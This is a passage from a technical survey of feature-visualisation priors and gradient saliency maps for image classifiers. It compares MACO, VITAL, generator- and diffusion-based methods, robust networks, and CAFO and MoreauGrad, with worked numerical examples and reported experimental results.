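
For a class, the references are 50 random training photographs of that class. For an inner unit, the method cuts the training photographs into patches, ranks them by how strongly they activate the unit, and keeps the top 50 from different photographs. The loss then treats each channel in four steps:

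1. Sort the channel's activations across all positions in each reference image.
2. Average the sorted lists, so that the largest values are averaged together, then the second largest, and so on.
3. Sort the activations of the optimised image and give each the target value of the same rank.
4. Take the mean squared difference between the activations and their targets.

Suppose a channel has four positions and two reference images with activations (6, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 4, 0, 0). Sorting each image's activations and averaging them rank by rank gives 0, 0, 1, 5. If the optimised image has activations (5, 4, 3, 0), its targets are (5, 1, 0, 0), and the loss is (0 + 9 + 9 + 0)/4 = 4.5. The reference images typically contain one strong response and the optimised image contains three, so VITAL's loss suppresses the extra copies, which most other priors allow.

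Sorting the activations discards their positions, and the loss treats each channel separately. An image could therefore have the right amount of eye, fur and ear in the wrong places, although units in deep layers respond to some arrangements of parts. Görgün and colleagues report that VITAL does poorly on complex layouts such as an ambulance, and that its image of a Persian cat had an unrealistic structure.

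In a ResNet50, matching early layers reproduces colours and textures, while matching deeper layers adds shapes and more high-frequency noise. The first and last blocks are enough for good images, but the main experiments use five layers. VITAL also keeps jitter and adds weak total variation and magnitude penalties to remove the remaining noise.

### Restricting the match to what the unit uses

If most photographs that excite an ear detector also show grass, matching their activations should put grass in the optimised image, whether or not the detector uses it. VITAL addresses this problem with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a unit's value backwards, layer by layer, among the activations that contributed to it. VITAL multiplies each activation by its relevance before sorting, so a channel that responds to grass but contributes nothing to the ear detector has values near zero.

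Görgün and colleagues use these weights for inner units but normally leave them out for classes. When the weights were included for "agaric", a type of mushroom, the image showed mainly the cap and its spore colour. Without them, it showed a more complete mushroom, including the stem. They describe this as a trade-off between how easily people understand an image and how faithful it is to the network's reasoning. A standard VITAL class image may thus contain parts that hardly affect the class score.

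### How well VITAL works

The table shows two measures for class images. "Own network" is the percentage that the visualised network assigns to the intended class. "CLIP" is the percentage that a separate model, trained to match images with text, labels correctly.

| Network | Own network, MACO | Own network, VITAL | CLIP, MACO | CLIP, VITAL | CLIP, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 29.4 | 99.9 | 12.9 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
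| DenseNet121 | 9.2 | 99.9 | 9.3 | 58.7 | 70.6 |
| ConvNeXt-base | 66.1 | 100.0 | 7.2 | 63.5 | 65.7 |
| ViT-L-16 | 44.3 | 99.8 | 3.9 | 68.2 | 64.8 |
| ViT-L-32 | 24.9 | 89.6 | 17.5 | 56.0 | 65.8 |

The gap is very large, but MACO's figures are hard to reconcile with its original evaluation, where other classifiers recognised 82% to 97% of the images made for ResNetV2, whereas here a ResNet50 fails to recognise most of the images made for it. The networks, image sizes and implementations differ, and MACO seems sensitive to such choices. At 1,024 pixels instead of 224, the ResNet50 recognised only 2.1% of its images.

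High accuracy on the visualised network is also weak evidence for VITAL. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs from outside the class to the references, accuracy stayed at 99.9% but the CLIP figure fell from 66.6% to 47.3%. CLIP is more independent, but it measures whether an image looks like the class, and much of that likeness already comes from the references.

Results for inner units are more informative, because there is no class name to recognise. A test on 90 neurons compared the generated images with the 50 photographs that excited each neuron most. On average, VITAL images activated the neurons slightly more than these photographs did, and MACO images activated them much less. The MACO result is surprising, because the method maximises activation. One possible reason is that MACO optimises enlarged crops, so the whole image shows the pattern at a smaller scale than the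 neuron prefers.

In a study with 58 people, participants rated VITAL images higher than MACO images on how well they fitted a class name and how well they matched the patches that excite an inner unit. Participants also described class images in their own words, and even for the weakest 5% of VITAL images, the descriptions had a similarity of nearly 0.5 to the correct name, against about 0.25 for the other methods. A second study, with 42 people, repeated the test with hidden squares. For nine inner units, participants were right in 95.2% of cases with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the Fourier method. Görgün and colleagues report no group without visualisations, which matters because in a pilot for the MACO study, people who saw none were right in 83% of trials.

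Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, found that networks process feature visualisations very differently from natural images. VITAL reduces this difference because it is designed to make the activations resemble those of photographs. The resemblance is therefore not independent evidence that a VITAL image is faithful.

### Choosing between the two

| | MACO | VITAL |
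|---|---|---|
| Objective | Raise the value of the unit | Match the activations of reference images |
| Taken from photographs | One average spectrum for all units | 50 photographs or patches for each unit |
| Fixed | The strength of every wave, exactly | Nothing exactly; the distribution in each channel, approximately |
| Free | The phase of every wave | All pixels, and the position of each activation |
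| Time per class image | 23–28 seconds | About 40 seconds |
| Time per inner unit | Not given separately | 2–3 minutes |

Görgün and colleagues measured these times, which include computing the reference distributions. The difference is small for one image but adds up when visualising thousands of inner units.

*Feature Visualization*'s Fourier method did badly on large modern networks, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) still presents MACO as the method that made visualisation possible there without a parametric image prior. In an independent application, *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) used MACO to visualise the six neurons that contributed most to a prediction. A ResNet-50 assigned 92% of the resulting images to the original class, but a vision transformer assigned only 11%. Replacing the neurons with sparse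 autoencoder features raised the transformer's figure to 99% and lowered the ResNet-50's to 83%. The prior stayed the same, so the transformer's poor result came from the choice of unit.

### When the average does not suit the unit

Statistics that describe photographs in general may be wrong for a particular unit. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image, such as one that exposes a spurious feature, may have to depart from the natural spectrum. For example, if a unit responds to a fine grid across the whole picture, MACO can give the grid only a tiny share of the energy, and an accurate image of the grid would score badly on measures of realism.

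Zhou and colleagues class both MACO and VITAL as activation maximisation and argue that the regularisation itself leaves artefacts, because the images it favours do not follow the distribution of natural ones. The label fits VITAL less well, since VITAL does not maximise the unit's activation. But its averaged target has a related weakness. If half of a class's photographs show one large object and half show many small ones, the average matches neither kind of photograph.

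The natural response is to use more specific statistics. Görgün and colleagues divide the references into clusters and make one image for each cluster. For one ResNet50 channel, MACO had produced an image that mixed unrelated patterns, while their method produced separate images of a burrito and a dog's body. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) goes further by starting from a single photograph and optimising it to strengthen the feature while keeping the image similar to the original.

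More specific statistics also carry more information about what the visualisation is meant to find. MACO gives every unit the same spectrum, so when two units produce different images under the same settings and starting phases, the difference comes from the network. With VITAL, the difference may come from the reference photographs. For a class unit, one can check this by keeping the photographs fixed and changing the network. Details that appear with every network may come more from the photographs than from anything the networks share, but the photographs alone can't explain details that appear with only some networks.

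## Generators, diffusion models and robust networks as priors

MACO and VITAL take only summary statistics from photographs. A network that has learned to generate realistic images holds far more information, including which parts make up a dog and what usually surrounds a lawn mower. When used as a prior, it can therefore add whole objects and scenes to the visualisation.

### Searching a generator's codes

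A generator G turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, kept the weights of the generator and the classifier fixed and optimised only the code y:

maximise s(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

Each step generates an image from the code, runs the classifier on it, and passes the gradient back through the image to the code. The search can only reach images that the generator can produce.

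Their generator reverses part of CaffeNet, turning codes, the 4,096 activations of CaffeNet's first fully connected layer, back into an image. During training, each generated image had to match the original photograph pixel by pixel, produce similar activations in a comparison network, and fool a discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated images from real ones.

Nguyen and colleagues chose λ, the step size and the number of steps by looking for the best pictures, and set λ to 0.005. They also clipped each number in the code to between zero and three of its standard deviations, measured on validation photographs, which improved the images substantially.

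The results also depend on which layer supplies the codes. Optimising codes from a convolutional layer, where each number depends on a small area of the image, produced highly repeated fragments. Objects were much more coherent with codes from a fully connected layer, where each number depends on the whole image. These codes therefore supply the overall structure that penalties on pixels and their neighbours can't.

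### How surroundings get into the image

A penalty on pixels pulls every uninfluential pixel towards grey. Penalising the generator's input code instead pulls the whole image towards the generator's output for a code of zeros, without penalising any pixel individually.

Consider a generator that turns a single code number y into two pixels, a lawn-mower pixel x₁ = y and a grass pixel x₂ = 2y. The two rise together because mowers and grass occurred together in the generator's training photographs. If the unit responds only to the mower, with score s = 4x₁, and the penalty is 0.5y², the objective is 4y − 0.5y². This is highest at y = 4, so the image is (4, 8). The same penalty applied to the pixels instead of the code would give (4, 0). Even if grass slightly lowers the score, with s = 4x₁ − x₂, the best code is y = 2 and the image is (2, 4), with the grass still brighter than the mower.

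A real generator's code has thousands of numbers, and it can often draw a mower without grass, so the two are less tightly linked. But even if the background doesn't affect the unit's activation, the generator still fills it with something plausible. Realistic surroundings in a single image are therefore no evidence that the unit responds to them.

Nguyen and colleagues took a more favourable view, arguing that grass in an optimised "lawn mower" image should make us more confident that the neuron has learned to use that context. They also tested how much of their images came from the prior by training three new classifiers, each on 1,000 classes of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 1,000 classes of altered copies. For one classifier, the copies were cut into quarters and reassembled in random order. For the second, their colour channels were swapped, and for the third, they were blurred.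 Using the same generator throughout, they produced images for the altered classes that showed cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out detail.

These results show that the generator doesn't make every unit's image well formed and naturally coloured. They don't answer the question about the grass, because each alteration changed both the object and its surroundings. Testing the effect of context would require a class whose object appears equally often against every kind of background.

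Comparing classifiers while keeping the generator fixed gives better evidence. The supplement to *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* follows CaffeNet through its training. Early images for "swimming trunks" showed people against blue ocean, and by about 300,000 iterations they had gradually changed to show the clothing itself. The generator was the same at every stage, so the change must come from the classifier.

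The supplement also examines why many dog classes came out as patches of fur instead of whole animals. In five classes with this kind of problem, few training photographs showed the whole subject in a standard view: 2% for "school bus" and 3% for "tabby cat", compared with 31% for "table lamp". Moving the standard-view photographs into their own classes and training a new classifier produced images of an entire bus and of a cat facing the viewer, which showed that the earlier fragments had reflected the training photographs.

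The generator also draws human and animal faces badly, so the lack of a clear face in a unit's image is weak evidence about what the unit detects. Image quality fell for GoogLeNet and fell further for ResNet-50, perhaps because their architectures differ more from CaffeNet's, though their greater depth may also explain it. Because the prior is so strong, a clear image is poor evidence of a good classifier. A classifier that had memorised a tenth of ImageNet, with a validation accuracy of only 20.2%, still gave recognisable class images, though they were worse than those from a well-trained network.

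### A learned prior on the code

Class images made this way look much alike. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, different random starts nearly always gave a close-up of the plant against green. In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen and colleagues addressed this by replacing the simple penalty on the code with a learned prior:

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + ε₁(D(yₜ) − yₜ) + ε₂ ∂log p(c|G(yₜ))/∂y + noise

The ε₂ term raises the log-probability of the class c, and the noise keeps the search moving. D is a denoiser, a network that estimates the clean code from a corrupted one. The step from a code to its denoised version points towards more typical codes. (D(y) − y)/σ² approximates the gradient of log p(y) when the denoiser has learned to remove Gaussian noise of small variance σ². For a standard Gaussian, the best denoiser maps y to y/(1 + σ²), so the formula gives −y/(1 + σ²), which is close to the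 true gradient, −y. The older method shrank the code towards zero at each step, which assumes that every unit follows this Gaussian.

Training a separate denoiser on codes made the search explore faster but did not improve the pictures. The best version instead generated an image from the code, ran that image through CaffeNet to get a new code, and used the new code as D(y). Its images were far more diverse even though its noise was almost zero (10⁻¹⁷), so the variety came mainly from the learned prior. A large ε₁ pulled the images towards generic ones that no longer showed the class.

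This variety helps reveal when a unit responds to several things. For one AlexNet neuron that earlier work had labelled a face detector, the method produced human faces, dog faces, and objects that barely resemble faces, such as the windows of a house. A single best image would not have shown this range. The generator still limited what the method could draw. When a captioning network replaced the classifier, the method failed to draw good images of "people" or "giraffe", which are not categories in the generator's training set.

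### Steering a diffusion model with a prompt

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. Text-to-image versions also take a prompt. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, optimise the prompt instead of an image or a code:

maximise over t: E[s(G(z, t))]

Here t is the prompt, z is the initial noise, and E is the average over z. The objective has no penalty R because the diffusion model already favours realistic images. The method draws new noise at every optimisation step, since a prompt optimised for one fixed z works only with that z. Like jitter, this favours content that survives random changes. Passing gradients through hundreds of denoising steps would be slow, so the method uses a fast variant that needs fewer than ten.

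Pennisi and colleagues object that earlier generator priors can produce only what was in the generator's training data, which makes new biases hard to find. Diffusion models have the same limit, though one trained on a broad collection of captioned images should have fewer gaps. In one of their examples, the images that maximised the "padlock" class showed a wooden pattern and no padlock. This is better evidence that the classifier responds to wood than an image of a padlock in front of wood would be, because the wooden pattern alone was enough to raise the class output.

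They use the same idea to detect spurious features, which often accompany a class without being part of it. For each of the five most important features of a class, the method generates ten images that excite both the feature and the class. A segmentation model then measures how much of each image the class object occupies. If the average share falls below a threshold, the method labels the feature spurious.

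The optimised prompt is a "soft" one, made of vectors that need not correspond to any words. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, restrict the search to real words so that people can read the prompt. Their method works as follows:

1. Write a sentence with blanks, and put a few adjustable vectors in front of it.
2. Let BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanks, choose the missing words.
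3. Give the completed sentence to the diffusion model and run the classifier on the resulting image.
4. Pass the gradient back through the image and the words to the vectors, using a differentiable approximation to the choice of a word.

The gradient was too weak after such a long path, so Carnemolla and colleagues track how well each word has done on average and also train the vectors to make BERT predict the best word so far. In a study, 100 people compared generated images with heatmaps of the regions that a classifier used. They favoured DEXTER for similarity in meaning and context, and DiffExplainer for similarity in shape, texture and colour. This is roughly what one would expect if real words convey meaning well but visual detail poorly.

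Zhou and colleagues call this loss an information bottleneck. A prompt can produce only images that the diffusion model associates with some text, and many inner units respond to patterns that are hard to describe in words. In their test on one wing-like sparse autoencoder feature, DEXTER reached an activation of 1.4 at best, while the other methods reached about 15. DiffExplainer reached a high activation, but its images often showed different subjects from the photographs that activated the same feature. The problem is smaller for class outputs because a class usually has a name.

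### Guiding the diffusion model directly

Zhou and colleagues remove the prompt and let the unit guide the denoising itself. They start from the distribution p(x) of natural images and look for the distribution q that changes p as little as possible while raising the unit's average value to a chosen level m. They measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p), which is zero when the distributions are equal and grows as q favours images that are rare under p. The solution is the tilted density

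q_β(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one and the required level m determines β. A small example shows the effect. Suppose that 90% of photographs give a unit the value 0, 9% give it 2, and 1% give it 4.

| | Value 0 | Value 2 | Value 4 | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (β = 0) | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.22 |
| β = 1 | 43% | 32% | 26% | 1.7 |
| β = 2 | 3% | 14% | 84% | 3.6 |

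The tilted density still includes the middle group, with a share of 32% at β = 1 and 14% at β = 2, whereas picking only the most exciting photographs would discard it. Within each group, the photographs keep their natural proportions, so if half of the photographs with the value 4 contain grass, half of the samples with that value do too.

The density also gives the bottleneck an exact form. For any distribution q whose average activation is at least m,

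KL(q‖p) ≥ KL(q_β‖p) + KL(q‖q_β)

A distribution that a prompt can produce is therefore further from natural images than the tilted one is, by at least its distance from the tilted one. The inequality doesn't determine that distance for a given unit, so finding out how much prompts lose requires experiments.

To sample from the tilted density, the method, called EnergyDPS, adds one term to each step of an ordinary diffusion model. At noise level i, with the current noisy image xᵢ:

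1. Estimate the clean image behind the noise: x̂₀ = (xᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)u) / √aᵢ, where u is the diffusion model's estimate of the gradient of the log density, and aᵢ rises from near 0 to near 1 as the noise disappears.
2. Take the usual denoising step, which gives x′.
3. Compute the unit's value on x̂₀ and its gradient with respect to xᵢ.
4. Set xᵢ₋₁ = x′ + ζᵢβ ∂s(x̂₀)/∂xᵢ, where ζᵢ is a step size.

The procedure needs no training for each unit, which matters when there are thousands of them, but its guidance is approximate. Exact guidance would average exp(βs) over all the clean images that could lie behind a noisy image, whereas EnergyDPS evaluates the unit only on a single estimate, x̂₀, which is blurry in the early steps. Zhou and colleagues also switch the guidance off whenever the activation exceeds a preset cap, to prevent extreme values. Their proof that the method samples from q_β applies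 to the ideal version, without the approximation or the cap.

### Why the single best image may be untypical

The Gaussian example in the first section showed that the most probable image under a prior can be unlike almost all samples from it. Now suppose p is a standard Gaussian and a unit computes a weighted sum s(x) = w·x. Completing the square shows that the tilted density, proportional to p(x)exp(βs(x)), is a Gaussian with the same spread, centred on βw. The best image is therefore βw, the unit's own pattern scaled by β. It leaves out the ordinary variation in a typical sample, which has length about √d, where d is the number of pixel values.

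For a colour image of 227 × 227 pixels, √d is about 393. Suppose β raises the unit's average value by 20 standard deviations, which is a very strong response. The pattern βw then has length 20 and makes up about 0.3% of a typical sample's squared length, whereas the best image consists of the pattern alone.

Running the optimisation from many random starts doesn't solve this. Zhou and colleagues prove that if an optimiser lands near the peak with random errors, it misses nearly all the typical images unless those errors are as large as the typical variation.

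Whether an untypical image is a problem depends on what the viewer wants to know. In the linear example, the best image shows what the unit computes and leaves out everything it ignores. Samples show the same pattern in varied images, so the viewer has to work out which part matters. The stronger reason to sample is that a real unit may have several preferred patterns, and the best image may show only one of them. For one feature, Zhou and colleagues found that samples at moderate activation mainly showed green, court-like surfaces with line markings. At high activation, the samples consistently contained a tennis ball, while the surroundings varied more. An image optimised for the highest activation would probably have shown the ball but not the court.

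### A test on 100 features

Zhou and colleagues tested the methods on DINOv3, a large vision network trained without labels. They used 100 randomly chosen features from a transcoder, a variant of a sparse autoencoder, and tuned each method to reach similar activations. They then showed four people and two AI models four images per feature and method, without revealing the method. These raters described what the images had in common and rated how clear the shared concept was, from 1 (no visible shared concept) to 4 (very clear). The table also gives the compute used per sample on one Nvidia H100 processor.

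| Method | Human mean | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Seconds | Peak memory (MiB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 | 48 | 7,765 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 | 217 | 26,471 |
| EnergyDPS | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 | 96 | 14,567 |

All six raters gave EnergyDPS the highest average, but the published human means match the scores of only the first three people. With all four people included, the means are 2.88 for EnergyDPS, 2.02 for MACO and 1.79 for DiffExplainer, so EnergyDPS still leads but MACO overtakes DiffExplainer. The raters also disagreed widely about MACO. One person gave it 2.77, close to their 2.90 for EnergyDPS, and another gave it 1.02. It is also unclear whether the baseline implements MACO, because the paper describes it as direct optimisation of pixels and doesn't mention the fixed Fourier magnitudes that define the method.

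A more basic limit is that the raters judged whether four images shared a clear concept, not whether the feature detects that concept. A prior that always added the same plausible background could therefore score well. Another of their experiments shows that images can activate a feature almost equally and still show very different things. They guided the samples with both a feature and a text description of a great white shark. As they increased the weight of the description, the pictures changed markedly, while the feature's activation stayed between about 16 and 18.

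The prior also affects automatic measures of quality. When Zhou and colleagues replaced their ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on faces, one such score fell from 0.579 to 0.479, which they take as a sign that a narrow prior distorts the explanation. But the face model still scored higher than MACO (0.423) and DiffExplainer (0.326), although most of the 100 features presumably have nothing to do with faces. Evidently, images score higher on this measure when they have the polish that any diffusion model provides.

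Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior favours plausible pictures and may miss evidence that looks unnatural but that the network uses. Stronger guidance reduces this risk but does not remove it. For one feature, the samples moved steadily further from the diffusion model's unguided images as the activation rose. Guidance can therefore partly override the prior, but a pattern that the diffusion model can barely generate may still never appear.

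### Networks that carry the prior in their weights

Another approach changes the classifier instead of the search. Adversarial training teaches a network to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to its input. For each training photograph x, the algorithm looks for the change δ, no larger than ε, that most increases the classification error, and then adjusts the weights w to reduce the error on the changed photograph:

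minimise over w: E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ)]

A network trained this way is called robust. A two-pixel example shows why its gradients look different. Suppose that pixel x₁ separates two classes and pixel x₂ is zero in every photograph. The scores x₁ + 5x₂ and x₁ then agree on all the photographs, so ordinary training does not favour either. Gradient ascent on x₁ + 5x₂ moves five times as far along x₂ as along x₁, towards images unlike any photograph. But a change of size ε to the image can lower x₁ + 5x₂ by up to 5.1ε, and x₁ by at most ε. Adversarial training therefore favours the score x₁, and gradient ascent on that score changes only the pixel that separates the classes in real photographs.

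A robust network's weights act as the image prior that a penalty would otherwise supply. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* that gradient ascent on the inner units of robust networks gives recognisable patterns without added regularisation. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used the same approach in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* to generate images of whole classes. They started from random draws of a Gaussian fitted to photographs of the target class, so some of the colour and layout may come from the starting image, as with average photographs.

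*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) attributes the recognisable gradients of robust networks to robustness against changes that lead away from the set of natural images. In the example, this means ignoring x₂ while still responding to x₁. On this account, penalising large gradients or adding random noise during training can also produce recognisable gradients, as adversarial training does. Too much robustness makes the gradients less recognisable, because the network also stops responding to real differences between photographs.

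A class image from a robust network describes only that network. In the example, the ordinary classifier may really use the weight of 5 on x₂, which the robust one has lost. Using the robust network's cleaner image to explain the ordinary one would hide the sensitivity that makes ordinary networks easy to fool. The "padlock" image made of wood came from a robust ResNet-50, so it doesn't show that an ordinary ResNet-50 has the same bias.

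### When a learned prior is worth its added content

A learned prior is most useful when weaker priors reach a high activation but produce images that nobody can interpret, as often happens with inner features of large networks. Its images then suggest what the unit might detect. Prompts suit class outputs, where a readable description is an advantage. Direct guidance is better for inner features because it doesn't require the pattern to have a name and is faster than DiffExplainer. Four images for each of 1,000 features would take about 107 hours with EnergyDPS, 241 with DiffExplainer and 53 with MACO.

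A learned prior is a poor choice for studying backgrounds, textures or image artefacts, because it fills them in or cleans them up. Visualising a unit that responds to a fine grid or compression noise requires a weak prior that allows such patterns. The generator's training data should also resemble the classifier's. A generator trained on everyday photographs is of little use for visualising a network that classifies brain scans, and may turn an unfamiliar structure into a familiar object.

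It makes sense to run a weak prior before a learned one and keep its images for comparison. If a dog's head appears with both priors, the learned prior has mostly improved its appearance. A lawn that appears only with the learned prior is best treated as the generator's addition until a test on the classifier shows otherwise. As with the simpler priors, comparisons between units or networks need the same settings throughout, which here include the generator, guidance strength and starting noise. A robust network is worth visualising when people will use it, or when the question is what robustness has changed.

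## Class saliency maps from gradients

Activation maximisation follows the gradient for hundreds of steps, whereas a gradient saliency map needs only the gradient at a photograph. The map is also the solution to a penalised optimisation problem, so it has a prior even though nobody explicitly adds a penalty to make it. Other penalties give sparser or smoother maps of the same photograph.

### From photograph to map

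Simonyan and colleagues started from a class score that is a weighted sum of the pixels, s(x) = w·x + b. The size of each weight then shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum, but close to a photograph x₀ a first-order expansion approximates it by one:

s(x₀ + d) ≈ s(x₀) + w·d, where w = ∂s/∂x at x₀

Here d is a small change to the photograph. The weights depend on x₀, so every photograph has its own map. The procedure has five steps:

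1. Run the network on the photograph and choose a class, usually the one with the highest score.
2. Compute w with one backward pass.
3. Take the absolute value of every entry.
4. For each pixel, keep the largest of its values for red, green and blue.
5. Repeat this for ten cropped and mirrored versions of the photograph, and average the maps.

The network has learned from class labels alone, so nobody has to draw boxes or outlines around objects.

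Taking absolute values and keeping only the largest channel discards information. A pixel with a gradient of 0.2 for red, −0.9 for green and 0.5 for blue gets a saliency of 0.9, although raising all three channels by one unit would lower the score by only 0.2. The map also shows how sensitive the score is to each pixel, which can differ from how much the pixel contributes to it. If the score is 4x₁ + x₂ and x₁ = 0, the first pixel adds nothing to the score but has a saliency of 4. A common variant, gradient × input, multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value and would give this pixel zero.

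An earlier method, the deconvolutional network of Zeiler and Fergus, also passes a signal backwards from a unit to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this computation matches the gradient calculation at convolution and max-pooling layers but differs at ReLUs. The gradient calculation passes the signal back through a ReLU only if the ReLU's input was positive for the photograph, whereas the deconvolutional network does so only if the backward signal is positive. If the input was −2 and the backward signal is 3, the gradient calculation passes back 0 and the deconvolutional network passes back 3. The deconvolutional network's pictures can therefore reflect paths that were inactive for the photograph.

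### The best small change

Simonyan and colleagues also offered another reading of the map: it marks the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. An optimisation problem makes this exact. Among all changes d, find the one that maximises

w·d − λ‖d‖²

This objective is the same as in the earlier linear example, except that d is now a change to a photograph rather than a whole image, so the solution is again d = w/(2λ). The saliency map is therefore the size of the best small change under a squared penalty, up to a constant factor that disappears when we scale the map for display.

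Limiting the change in a different way gives a different map. The table uses the weights from the same example, w = (4, 1, 0.1, 0), and a limit of 1 in each case.

| Limit on the change | Best change | Rise in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of the summed squares (L2) | (0.97, 0.24, 0.02, 0) | 4.12 |
| Sum of the absolute values (L1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 4 |
| Absolute value of each pixel separately | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 5.1 |

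An L1 limit puts the whole change on the pixel with the largest gradient, even if the second-largest weight were 3.99. A limit on each pixel keeps only the gradient's signs, as the hard bound did for class images. All three rows come from the same network and gradient. The L2 map's advantage is that its values are proportional to w.

All of them also depend on the change being small. In a ReLU network, the expansion is exact until the change switches some ReLU on or off, and hiding a whole object will switch many.

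### Making the map sparse

Combining an L1 penalty with the squared one gives

w·d − λ₁ Σᵢ |dᵢ| − λ₂‖d‖²

For a positive weight, raising dᵢ is worthwhile only if wᵢ exceeds λ₁. The solution is an operation called soft thresholding:

dᵢ = sign(wᵢ) · max(|wᵢ| − λ₁, 0) / (2λ₂)

With both penalty weights at 0.5, the example gives (3.5, 0.5, 0, 0). The third pixel disappears, as it did with the earlier plain threshold of 0.5, but the ratio between the first two also grows from 4 to 7. Soft thresholding therefore removes weak pixels and exaggerates the relative differences between the rest.

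*Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (Singla, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) defines a saliency map with a method called CAFO, which uses the gradient of the classification loss, the negative log-probability of the class. This gradient also depends on the scores of the other classes, and it shrinks as the network becomes confident. With two classes and a probability of 99.9%, it is only 0.001 times the difference between the gradients of the two scores. A threshold that suits an uncertain prediction could therefore blank out the whole map for a confident one.

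For this reason, Singla and colleagues choose λ₁ separately for each photograph. They start at 0.00001 and repeatedly multiply by 10 until the map is empty. They then keep the map whose change produces the highest loss, out of those in which at least 75% of the pixels are zero. They argue that with properly chosen penalty weights, the map reflects the sparsity that the network uses. But their rule requires at least three quarters of the map to be blank whatever the network uses, so the size of the blank area doesn't show how sparse that use is, as with clipped class images.

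The L1 term was meant to account for pixels that matter as a group. It cannot do so in the first-order objective, which is a sum of separate terms, one for each pixel. Each pixel's best change therefore depends only on its own gradient, and CAFO ranks the pixels it keeps exactly as the plain gradient does, apart from how the colour channels are combined.

Detecting interactions between pixels requires at least a second-order term, ½dᵀHd, where the Hessian H describes how each pixel's gradient changes as the other pixels change. Singla and colleagues add this term in a method called CASO. In a ReLU network the class score is piecewise linear, so its Hessian is zero almost everywhere, and the curvature of the loss comes entirely from the softmax. Singla and colleagues prove that the term hardly affects the map when there are many classes and the predicted one has a probability close to 1, because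 the Hessian then acts almost only along the gradient.

A test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 left out the L1 penalty to isolate the effect of the Hessian. The maps with and without the Hessian were nearly the same for confident predictions but could differ substantially for uncertain ones. A network with sigmoid operations, which is not piecewise linear, showed a similar trend. The simpler map is therefore a good approximation for confident predictions, at least for small changes.

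The evidence that sparse maps are better is weaker. Singla and colleagues judged the maps by eye, partly on whether they highlighted the object rather than the background. An accurate map of a network that relies on the background would do badly on that criterion.

### Following the score beyond the first step

Zhang and Farnia (2023), in *MoreauGrad*, use the network's actual score in place of the linear approximation. They define

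s_ρ(x) = min over x̃ of [ s(x̃) + ‖x̃ − x‖²/(2ρ) ]

This function is the Moreau envelope of the score. Because it is a minimum, the best altered image x̃* scores no higher than the photograph x. The saliency map is the gradient of the envelope, (x − x̃*)/ρ, so it is again a penalised change, with 1/(2ρ) corresponding to λ. If the score is a weighted sum, the map is the weight vector w. For any smooth score, the map approaches the plain gradient as ρ goes to zero.

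The two maps differ when the slope changes as the input is perturbed. For the score 4·max(0, x₁) with ρ = 1, both maps give the pixel a value of 4 at x₁ = 10. At x₁ = 0.1, the gradient is still 4, but MoreauGrad gives 0.1 because the steep slope can remove very little of the score, which reaches its minimum of zero once the pixel is lowered by 0.1.

The envelope also limits how fast the map can change from one photograph to a similar one. Suppose that adding (κ/2)‖x‖² to the score makes it convex, and that ρ is below 1/κ. If the photograph changes by a distance of ε, the map then changes by at most

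ε / min(ρ, 1/κ − ρ)

With κ = 0.5 and ρ = 1, the map changes no more than the photograph does. A ReLU network may have kinks where no κ is large enough. Zhang and Farnia solve this by averaging the score over copies of the image with added Gaussian noise. If the steepest slope of the score is L and the noise has standard deviation σ, the averaged score satisfies the condition with κ = L/σ.

In practice they set ρ by a rule of thumb based on the average size of the training images, which gave ρ = 1 for their normalised data. This rule does not account for the network's curvature, so it cannot guarantee that ρ is below 1/κ. The maps looked better as ρ increased from 0 to 1, but very large values made the optimisation harder and could make the maps worse.

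The sparse version adds η Σᵢ |x̃ᵢ − xᵢ| to the expression in brackets. With ρ = 1 and η = 0.5, the linear example again gives changes of size (3.5, 0.5, 0, 0). A group-sparse version penalises the length of the change in each block of adjacent pixels, so the changes in a weak block all become zero together. If the first and third pixels of the example form one block and the other two form another, the sizes are (3.50, 0.5, 0.09, 0). The third pixel's change is now nonzero because the pixel shares a block with a strong one. This prior builds in the assumption that important pixels lie next to each other, which partly explains the connected regions in the map.

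Zhang and Farnia tested stability by making small changes to photographs, designed to alter the map. They used ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, two collections of small images, and an EfficientNet-b0 on ImageNet. The MoreauGrad maps changed less than those from several other gradient methods, and a larger share of their top-ranked pixels stayed at the top. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) gives a formal guarantee for that share, based on the gaps between values in a noise-averaged map.

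A stable saliency method gives similar maps for photographs that differ only in small, irrelevant ways. This is useful, but it doesn't make the maps accurate. A method that always highlighted the centre of the photograph would be perfectly stable, even when the class score depended on pixels elsewhere.

The sparse maps can suggest explanations for errors. One network classified a picture of a gas pump as a "tricycle", and the map highlighted a person between two wheels, which is a plausible reason for the mistake. One could test this explanation by hiding the person and checking whether the "tricycle" score falls.

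### Averaging over noisy copies

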